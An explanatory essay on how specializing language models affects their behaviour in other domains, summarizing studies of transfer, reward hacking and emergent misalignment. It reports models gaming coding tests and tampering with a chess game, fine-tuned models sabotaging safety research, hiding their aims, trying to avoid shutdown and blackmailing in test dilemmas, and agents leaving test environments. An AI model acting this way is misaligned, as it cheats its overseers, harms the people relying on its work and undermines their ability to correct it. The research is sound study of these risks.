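A network trained from scratch on one task can draw only on that task. Many specialists now start as general language models instead, though some are still trained from scratch. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments and found the field splitting into two branches, one dominated by language models and the other made up of systems built for particular domains.

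A specialist made from a language model can have a narrow goal and still keep its broad knowledge from pretraining, unless the specialist training overwrites that knowledge. The specialist training can also change how readily the model uses its knowledge outside the new task. Researchers measure this by training a model in one field and testing it in others.

### Reinforcement learning in one field

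Most of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores each one, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group, using a formula that Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

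Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer in eight is right, its $A_i$ is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

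Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, applied this method to copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems from a single field. The logic problems were about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the start and end of training:

| Training field | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
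|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 41 → 66 | 11 → 20 | 21 → 30 | 2 → 6 |
| Science | 42 → 63 | 10 → 37 | 22 → 26 | 2 → 4 |
| Logic | 36 → 61 | 8 → 22 | 21 → 98 | 3 → 6 |
| Puzzles | 40 → 58 | 11 → 29 | 20 → 33 | 2 → 29 |

Every kind of training raised the maths score by at least 18 percentage points, and logic problems helped almost as much as maths problems did. On logic, the copy trained on logic problems scored nearly 98 per cent (another comparison in the paper gives 88), while the copies trained on other fields scored between 26 and 33. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of maths in pretraining but little logic of this kind, so almost any practice at solving problems was enough to improve its maths.

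Some of these gains may have little to do with the subject. The science test, GPQA, offers four choices per question, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. All four copies began at about 10 per cent, probably because they often failed to give an answer that the checking program could read. Maths training raised the score to 20 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. Part of the improvement in maths may likewise come from learning to finish a solution and present the result in the required form.

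Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time, until accuracy stopped rising, so that each model had time to learn the answer format. The pattern was much the same. Maths, programming and science improved after training in other fields, but logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do improved meaningfully only with training in the same field.

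Training a model in a second field can also undo some of what it learned in the first. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, the maths training lowered its science score from 38 to 25 per cent. When they trained on maths first, the science score reached 41 per cent.

### Models that act

Exam questions are an imperfect guide to how agents perform, because agents take a series of actions and see the result of each. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model's success rate fell in the environment it had not been trained in.

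After training on Sokoban, the model's success at shopping fell from 34 to 15 per cent. It had only recently learned to shop, from 20 steps of reinforcement learning, so the skill may have been easy to lose. But training on shopping also cut its success at household tasks, which it had not been specifically trained on, from 26 to 11 per cent.

Similarity between tasks did little to prevent the loss of skills. The household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions, yet household training harmed laboratory performance more than Sokoban training did. Liu and colleagues suspect that training better preserves general skills when the environment contains a lot of information and requires long plans. When they added irrelevant details to the descriptions in Sokoban, the trained model succeeded at shopping 25 per cent of the time instead of 15.

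Alibaba's Qwen team got a very different result in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They trained a language model to predict what a computer terminal would display after each command, and another model rated the predictions against the real output. Training on terminal data alone raised the score for terminals from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100. Its predictions also improved for three environments it had not trained on, with scores rising from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for other tools.

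These improvements appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. It may also have learned what sort of answer the rating model preferred. The scores measure prediction rather than success at a task, so they don't contradict the losses that Liu and colleagues found. In a separate experiment, however, the Qwen team showed that prediction training could help agents complete tasks. Success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33 to 40 per cent. The average score on a test of using software functions also rose, from 62 to 71, although the prediction training had included no tasks of that kind.

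### Rewards compared with imitation

Developers can also specialize a model by imitation, training it to reproduce worked solutions from people or from a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Its scores on some of their tests, in per cent, were:

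| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning taught maths about equally well, and imitation was slightly better for planning. But imitation made the model much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning left that ability almost unchanged. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models with strong maths results. In most, the gains had not carried over to other fields, though models trained by reinforcement learning generally did better than those trained by imitation.

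In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by studying the same 14-billion-parameter models and smaller ones trained by the same recipe. Their results are more detailed than the earlier ones, but so not independent of them. They tested calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for mistakes. Reinforcement learning kept these skills fairly balanced, while imitation improved some and damaged others. Imitation made one 4-billion-parameter model about three times as good at catching mistakes in maths, but worse at listing cases and simulating processes.

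Both methods changed about 98 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's parameters, and by similar amounts, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. Bai and colleagues attribute it to what each method optimizes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and training only makes some of them more common and others less so. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's wording, even where it would almost never have written anything similar. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities much less than imitation did.

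In both comparisons, the imitating models copied a different model, so the effect of the training objective can't be separated from the effect of the text's source. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers would help show which matters more. For now, the training method roughly indicates how general a specialist remains. A specialist trained by reinforcement learning is likely to keep more of the original model's abilities than one trained by imitation, including any that could help it with a strategy outside its field.

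### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

Many of these results fit the explanation that the general model could already do much of what it seemed to learn, and that narrow training mainly made it do so more reliably.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with many attempts the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. This could happen if, for example, the original model had a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set, while the trained model always solved 60 per cent of the problems and never solved the rest. With one attempt, they would score 5 and 60 per cent. With 100 attempts, the original model would solve more than 99 per cent, and the trained one would still solve 60.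 Some of the original models' extra successes in real tests may have been lucky guesses, since bad reasoning can lead to a right answer, but the original models could also already have produced the trained models' solutions.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to missing rewards. If a model never solves a problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will produce at least one correct answer in about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts. If its chance is one in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 will contain a correct answer.

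A system faces this same difficulty when it has to find a long trick by accident, and broad pretraining can make the difficulty much smaller. In the earlier example, a trick with three unrewarded steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance, took about a million attempts. If a language model has read about similar tricks, it might still take the first step only 1 time in 100 but then take each of the others half the time. It would then need only about 400 attempts, even if the training data for its narrow task never mentioned the trick.

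*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving the smaller steps a model can already manage. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 60 per cent of the time. Whether this is a new ability or an old one made reliable is partly a question of definition, but the model now regularly does something it almost never did before.

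Cheng and colleagues offer more direct evidence from Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining data. The trained models solved more of them than the original models did, even when both had many attempts.

The logic results in *When Domains Interact* also count against the simplest version of the explanation, which is that training only teaches a model to work carefully through a problem. If that were true, practice at maths should have helped much more than it did with puzzles about people who lie or tell the truth. Either the model lacked the skill these puzzles require, or it had the skill and needed something more specific to bring it out.

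### What one word can do

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that a very small change can bring out an ability in a language model. They took Olmo-3-7B before it had any reinforcement learning and fixed only the opening of its answers, which was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its success rate on a set of competition maths problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent, and that training had raised the probability of the same opening from 14 to 65 per cent.

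The word "Okay" works because it opened 83 per cent of the artificially generated worked solutions in a late stage of the model's original training, not because it helps explain the maths. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and repeated the training on a smaller scale. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", a model trained on the unedited data solved 2 per cent of the problems, and in one case it ignored the question and made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data solved 37 per cent with the same opening.

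The effect resembles that of the hint in the fortress experiments, which helped people use a story they had already read. But that hint told people where to look, while "Chicken" worked purely by association. In another test, adding "Okay" at the first or second paragraph gave a success rate of about 70 per cent, while adding it later made the model do worse than it did with no cue.

The opening words of an answer could affect whether the model refused requests, as well as its maths. When an answer began with "I'm sorry", Olmo tended to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. When it began with "Okay" followed by a comma instead of the full stop and blank line, Olmo refused less and gave more harmful answers to unsafe requests.

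Adding a single word helped less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Making the original model start with "Alright" raised it to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and trained models side by side. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Where the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. The original model wrote everything else. Only about 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, but they raised the success rate to 18.4 per cent, achieving nine-tenths of the full gain.

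Making the original model more decisive was not enough. When the researchers used its own first choice at the points of disagreement, it solved only 14.7 per cent of the problems. Another method, which favoured choices the original model already considered likely, brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model some decisions that it would not usually have made, even though it already had most of the skill needed to carry them out.

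If strategies are like maths in this respect, a specialist's failure to find a strategy in testing is weak evidence that it can't, especially if the tests were all worded similarly.

### Working out a strategy during a task

A language model can also work out a strategy by reasoning during a task, with no further training. To do this, it has to predict what its actions will do. The Qwen team checked the predictions in the notes their agents wrote before acting against what happened. After prediction training, the share of correct predictions rose from 70 to 78 per cent.

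In one task, an agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the agent assumed that changing how the server routed messages would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations of this. After the training, it worked out that the server would reject the messages before routing them, changed the right setting and completed the task. This was legitimate work, but a model could use the same foresight to predict that interfering with a test would improve its score.

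In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a research organization, tested whether language models would do something similar in chess. They told the models to win against a powerful chess engine, and neither suggested nor forbade cheating. The engine was Stockfish, which is far stronger at chess than any of the models. The models could run commands on the computer where the game took place, so they could interfere with the game instead of playing it.

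OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 45 of 122 games (37 per cent) and won seven of them that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried in somewhat more than a tenth of its games but never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't normally do this, tried to interfere only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work. They evidently already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a hint to use it. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, which often interfered without any hint.

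Critics object that the instructions were ambiguous. Someone told to win and given control of the computer might reasonably conclude that any method was allowed, as in a hacking contest. If so, the experiment shows that models can find a strategy outside the game but gives little evidence about whether they would knowingly break a rule. An explicit ban would have been a harder test. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, explicit bans reduced such behaviour but did not end it.

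The role of reasoning is also less clear than the contrast between the models suggests. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models too, and they didn't interfere without a hint. The models also differed in their training, so some may have been repeating behaviour that had been rewarded on programming tasks. o1-preview's rate of interference dropped suddenly partway through the testing, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model, so the 37 per cent figure describes a system that soon changed.

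The choice of opponent probably raised the rates as well. The models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish fairly, so interfering offered nearly the largest possible gain. Ordinary work usually offers less to gain, but agents have also exceeded their intended limits outside chess. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments.

The chess models were general language models. If a company trained one further on chess, it would play better, win more games honestly and have less to gain from interfering. But if the company used reinforcement learning, the model would probably keep much of what it knew about computers, and practice at chess would give it no reason to leave the game's files alone.

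## Does learning to cheat at one task change conduct at others?

Training can give a model new skills, but it can also change how readily the model uses the skills it already has. For a system with broad knowledge, the second effect may matter more, because the system often already has the knowledge to carry out a strategy outside its task.

EleutherAI, a research organization, is developing a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. In *Investigating reward hacking*, its researchers trained language models to exploit some of these flaws and tested them on others. Exploiting such flaws is a form of specification gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking. After training, Alibaba's Qwen models exploited the new flaws more often, but only when explicitly asked to, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so even when they weren't asked. The Qwen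 models seem to have gained mainly skill at cheating, while the GPT-OSS models seem to have also become more willing to cheat.

All these models were still cheating on code. It would be more worrying if a specialist that learned to cheat at its task also became more likely to deceive people or work against its operators in unrelated situations.

### The insecure code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to broad misconduct, which they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention.

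According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, it wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers had selected these questions, so the 20 per cent figure does not estimate how often the model would give such answers in ordinary use.

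The rate varied widely between models. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect on ordinary questions, and a Qwen coding model showed a weaker effect than GPT-4o. The highest rate in the *Nature* article was about 50 per cent.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. The first paired the same requests with secure code. Models trained on it stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment either, although the assistant's responses were the same as in the original experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose mattered because it explained the insecure code without implying that the assistant had bad intentions.

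However, the stated purpose may have hidden some of the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when the team worded the questions like the training requests, with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of question. With GPT-4o, the educational wording produced misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time.

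Training on tasks other than code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write good and bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on bad advice in any one field produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

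In all these experiments, the model imitated deliberately bad text written by another model, so it might have picked up traces of that model's bad character. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Misalignment still emerged in several fields, even though a score carries far less information than a written example.

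### From harmless cheats to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately reward bad advice, but earlier cases of reward hacking show that many could reward cheating by accident. It therefore matters whether learning to cheat has the same effect as learning to give bad advice.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The trained models also cheated in new settings, for example by favoring less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. GPT-4.1 changed in ways unrelated to grading as well. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the training examples was harmful in itself. However, these models learned to cheat by imitating examples, whereas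 real reward hackers usually learn from rewards.

Anthropic came closer to real conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models, choosing ones where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

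The model also did worse on tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to appear well behaved while hiding its aims. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to undermine the work about 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

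When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but its broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose parameters are public. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions failed and the model could pass only by cheating. The cheating rate reached nearly 100 per cent, and misalignment rose with it. But models that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat.

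The researchers then tried giving the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

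### A cheap way to fit bad examples

The most popular explanation of these results is that training on narrow bad examples shifts a general trait. In pretraining, a model is trained on text by and about many kinds of people, including careless, sarcastic and malicious ones, and learns to continue text in any of their styles. Later training makes a helpful assistant the usual character. Since a malicious character would write insecure code more often than a helpful one, a shift towards malice makes all 6,000 examples more likely at once. Learning to write insecure code without changing anything else may require a more complicated adjustment. Soligo and colleagues made the related argument in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

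A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model is in effect guessing which of two characters wrote the examples. Each example multiplies the odds by a ratio $r$, the probability that the malicious character would write it divided by the probability that the helpful one would. After $n$ examples,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times r^{\,n}$$

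Suppose the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. If a malicious character would write flawed code half the time and a helpful one 5 per cent of the time, $r$ is 10, and three examples make the odds even. If the user has asked for flawed code to show students, both characters would supply it, so $r$ is about 1 and the odds hardly change. Permission to cheat has the same effect. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this and needs many more examples, but the calculation explains why identical code can have such different effects.

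Wang and colleagues looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features, to identify 2.1 million of them. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples and strengthened or weakened each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

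This is stronger evidence than a correlation because when the researchers changed the feature, the behaviour changed too. The feature's activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in that part of the study from the well-behaved ones. It had already risen when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a similar character in their written reasoning.

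Results from retraining a misaligned model also fit this explanation. After a model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of steps on good health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health training had apparently suppressed the general misalignment but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

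Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two ways of showing a model the same eight pieces of bad financial advice. When the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32.4 per cent of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7 per cent when it appeared as documents. Bad sports advice gave almost the same result. The effect depended on whether the text showed how the assistant behaves, as the shared-trait explanation would predict.

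Cheating could also spread without a change of character. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model trained on harmless shortcuts learns to treat whatever scores it as separate from the task. It could then look for weaknesses in any scoring system, without malice. This explains cheating on new tests better than it explains praise for dictators, and it could operate alongside a change of character.

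### Is there one trait or many?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on bad examples gave more misaligned answers to prompts that resembled those examples, rather than misbehaving more or less everywhere, as we would expect if the training had switched on a single evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they compared the original model's internal activity on the prompt with its activity on the training examples. The further a prompt was from the training examples by this measure, the less misaligned the answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Models that were instructed to be evil, without this training, showed no consistent pattern.

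The format of the examples mattered as well. Training on bad medical advice produced much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote the advice as computer code with the same content. Such format changes cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spread easily between subjects but less evenly between types of task. When tutoring, for example, models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned than models trained on bad critiques.

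Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which different datasets had shifted a model's internal activity. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction from its activity lowered that rate to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

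These findings are hard to reconcile with a single trait behind all bad conduct, but they are compatible with several related traits that appear in different situations. The OpenAI study also suggests several traits, since it found ten influential features, many related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different ones. A specialist model's bad habits seem most likely to spread to situations that resemble its training, perhaps more in the form of a request than in its subject.

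Even a slight resemblance to the training data can bring out misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but when one question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25 per cent when the instructions asked it to format its answers as code.

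Giving a model permission to cheat during training also doesn't prevent all misconduct elsewhere. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. Without that instruction, it then behaved well on unrelated questions. With the instruction, it gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the false training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When the other model had written them, even an instruction to answer trivia questions correctly could bring back some misconduct, apparently because its wording was similar to the original instruction's.

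### Inconsistent results

Emergent misalignment is harder to measure than the headline rates suggest, partly because fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models and 13 training datasets and found that coherence fell in every model. Susceptibility to misalignment varied widely and had no clear link to model size. Deception rose more consistently than other kinds of misconduct, but some wrong answers may have come from lost knowledge rather than a readiness to deceive.

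Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misalignment rates similar to those from training on deliberately bad code. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, tested this with odd but innocent preferences. After training a model on aesthetic tastes, the researchers discarded 282 of 1,200 answers as incoherent and counted 54 of the remaining 918, or 5.9 per cent, as misaligned. After training on toilet humour and similar preferences, the figure was 4.5 per cent. Another group had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but a rate of around 5 per cent isn't enough by itself to show that a model has inferred malice from its examples.

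Some apparent effects depend on details unrelated to conduct. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, much as in OpenAI's experiments. Most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could still move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour, but the recovery was no longer almost instant. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so this result doesn't overturn its finding, but it is a reason to check answer lengths there too.

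The Anthropic result has also proved hard to reproduce consistently. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four models whose parameters are public. When the instructions described the cheats, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, but broader misconduct was uneven. In a test where the model could frame a human colleague for wrongdoing, two versions of the same small model, trained identically except for their random starting conditions, did so in 65 and 39 per cent of trials. Both had misconduct rates of 10 per cent or less on most other tests. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misconduct, and in one version of the experiment its score improved.

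When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Jose and Stastny found a clear benefit from giving models permission to cheat, but they note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

The studies agree most clearly that a language model trained to cheat often becomes more likely to cheat elsewhere, especially on similar tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning also fits this pattern. Several laboratories have observed wider misconduct, such as sabotage, but nobody can yet reliably predict which models and training methods will produce it. The tendency to cheat may be enough on its own to produce a cross-domain strategy, because a specialist model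 that has learned to look for flaws in a test could also look for them in its owner's accounts without any malice.

### Good conduct spreads unevenly too

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good habit can spread from a narrow set of examples, as a bad one might, in Anthropic's Claude models. Its main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model, acting as an agent, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

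Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the assistant resisted temptation, reduced its misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on examples so similar to the test did not improve the model's results on separate, broader audits.

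In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on it reduced misconduct by about the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader audits. The reduction depended on the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

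The shared-trait explanation offers a reason for this. Both a principled character and one that merely expected to be caught would refuse to blackmail an engineer, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of which character is speaking. A good explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence or, in the terms of the earlier calculation, has a ratio further from 1.

Stories about AI systems that behave admirably, combined with documents about the constitution, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that the misconduct came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of conversations. They think that when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. It misbehaved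 more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training reduced the misconduct, even when the tools were no use for the task.

None of this guarantees that good conduct will carry over to a new situation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

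These experiments don't show that bad conduct spreads more readily than good, because the two kinds of result are judged by different standards. A rise in misconduct from 0 to 5 per cent counts as evidence that it has spread, but a fall from 22 to 15 per cent counts as a disappointment. Developers need good conduct in nearly every situation because even a few failures can cause harm. Measured by the size of the change, some of the training in good conduct spread at least as far as the training in bad conduct.

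### Systems without broad pretraining

Every model in these experiments began with broad pretraining, and the leading explanation depends on it. AlphaZero was never trained on text about villains, so it has no malicious character to shift towards. It also hasn't learned any link between cheating at a game and deceiving its operators. If it were rewarded for exploiting a flaw in its scoring program, training would strengthen the moves that exploited the flaw, but there is no obvious way for this to affect anything except its play.

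A second experiment by Jose and Stastny gives more direct support for the idea that earlier text determines what spreads. Learning to cheat did not normally change how often their model judged ethical questions by consequences. But when they first trained the model on about 19,000 artificial documents saying that reward hackers tend to reason that way, it began to do so much more often after learning to cheat. The reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, which differed only in the link the documents made between cheating and this kind of reasoning.

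They suspect that ordinary pretraining links cheating to general misconduct in the same way, and that the link is too strong for a much smaller set of approving documents to break. A better test would be to remove the link from a full pretraining dataset and repeat the experiment, but nobody has done this.

A system without such pretraining could still carry over a particular trick, as a habit tied to familiar inputs and outputs. The network trained on ordinary Hex kept playing to connect its stones in misère Hex, where connecting loses, so a learned habit can persist where it no longer suits the task. A five-in-a-row program that wins by naming a distant square might play the same move against a new opponent, and would win again if that opponent had the same weakness. A recommender that learned to polarize users with political posts might do the same with health posts if its network represented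 the two kinds of content in similar ways.

A habit of cheating could do real harm in a system whose ordinary outputs reach many people, such as a recommender, but a chess network that learned it could still only play moves.

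## What keeps a specialized system within its task?

A chess network can only output chess moves because its designers gave it no other outputs. Drexler argues that specialized systems will tend to stay within their tasks because abilities a task doesn't need take resources to build and run, so a developer who optimizes a system hard for one task will leave them out. He compares this to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. In the same way, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

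Drexler argues that stronger optimization should reduce a system's side effects on people when its task is limited in scope and duration and its score penalizes both those effects and resource use. Many AI safety researchers expect stronger optimization to make a system more dangerous, but Drexler replies that they usually have in mind open-ended goals and weak limits on resources. He adds that planning uses computing power too, so an efficient system wouldn't use any on schemes unrelated to its work.

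He also argues that any information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill only some of the gaps. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

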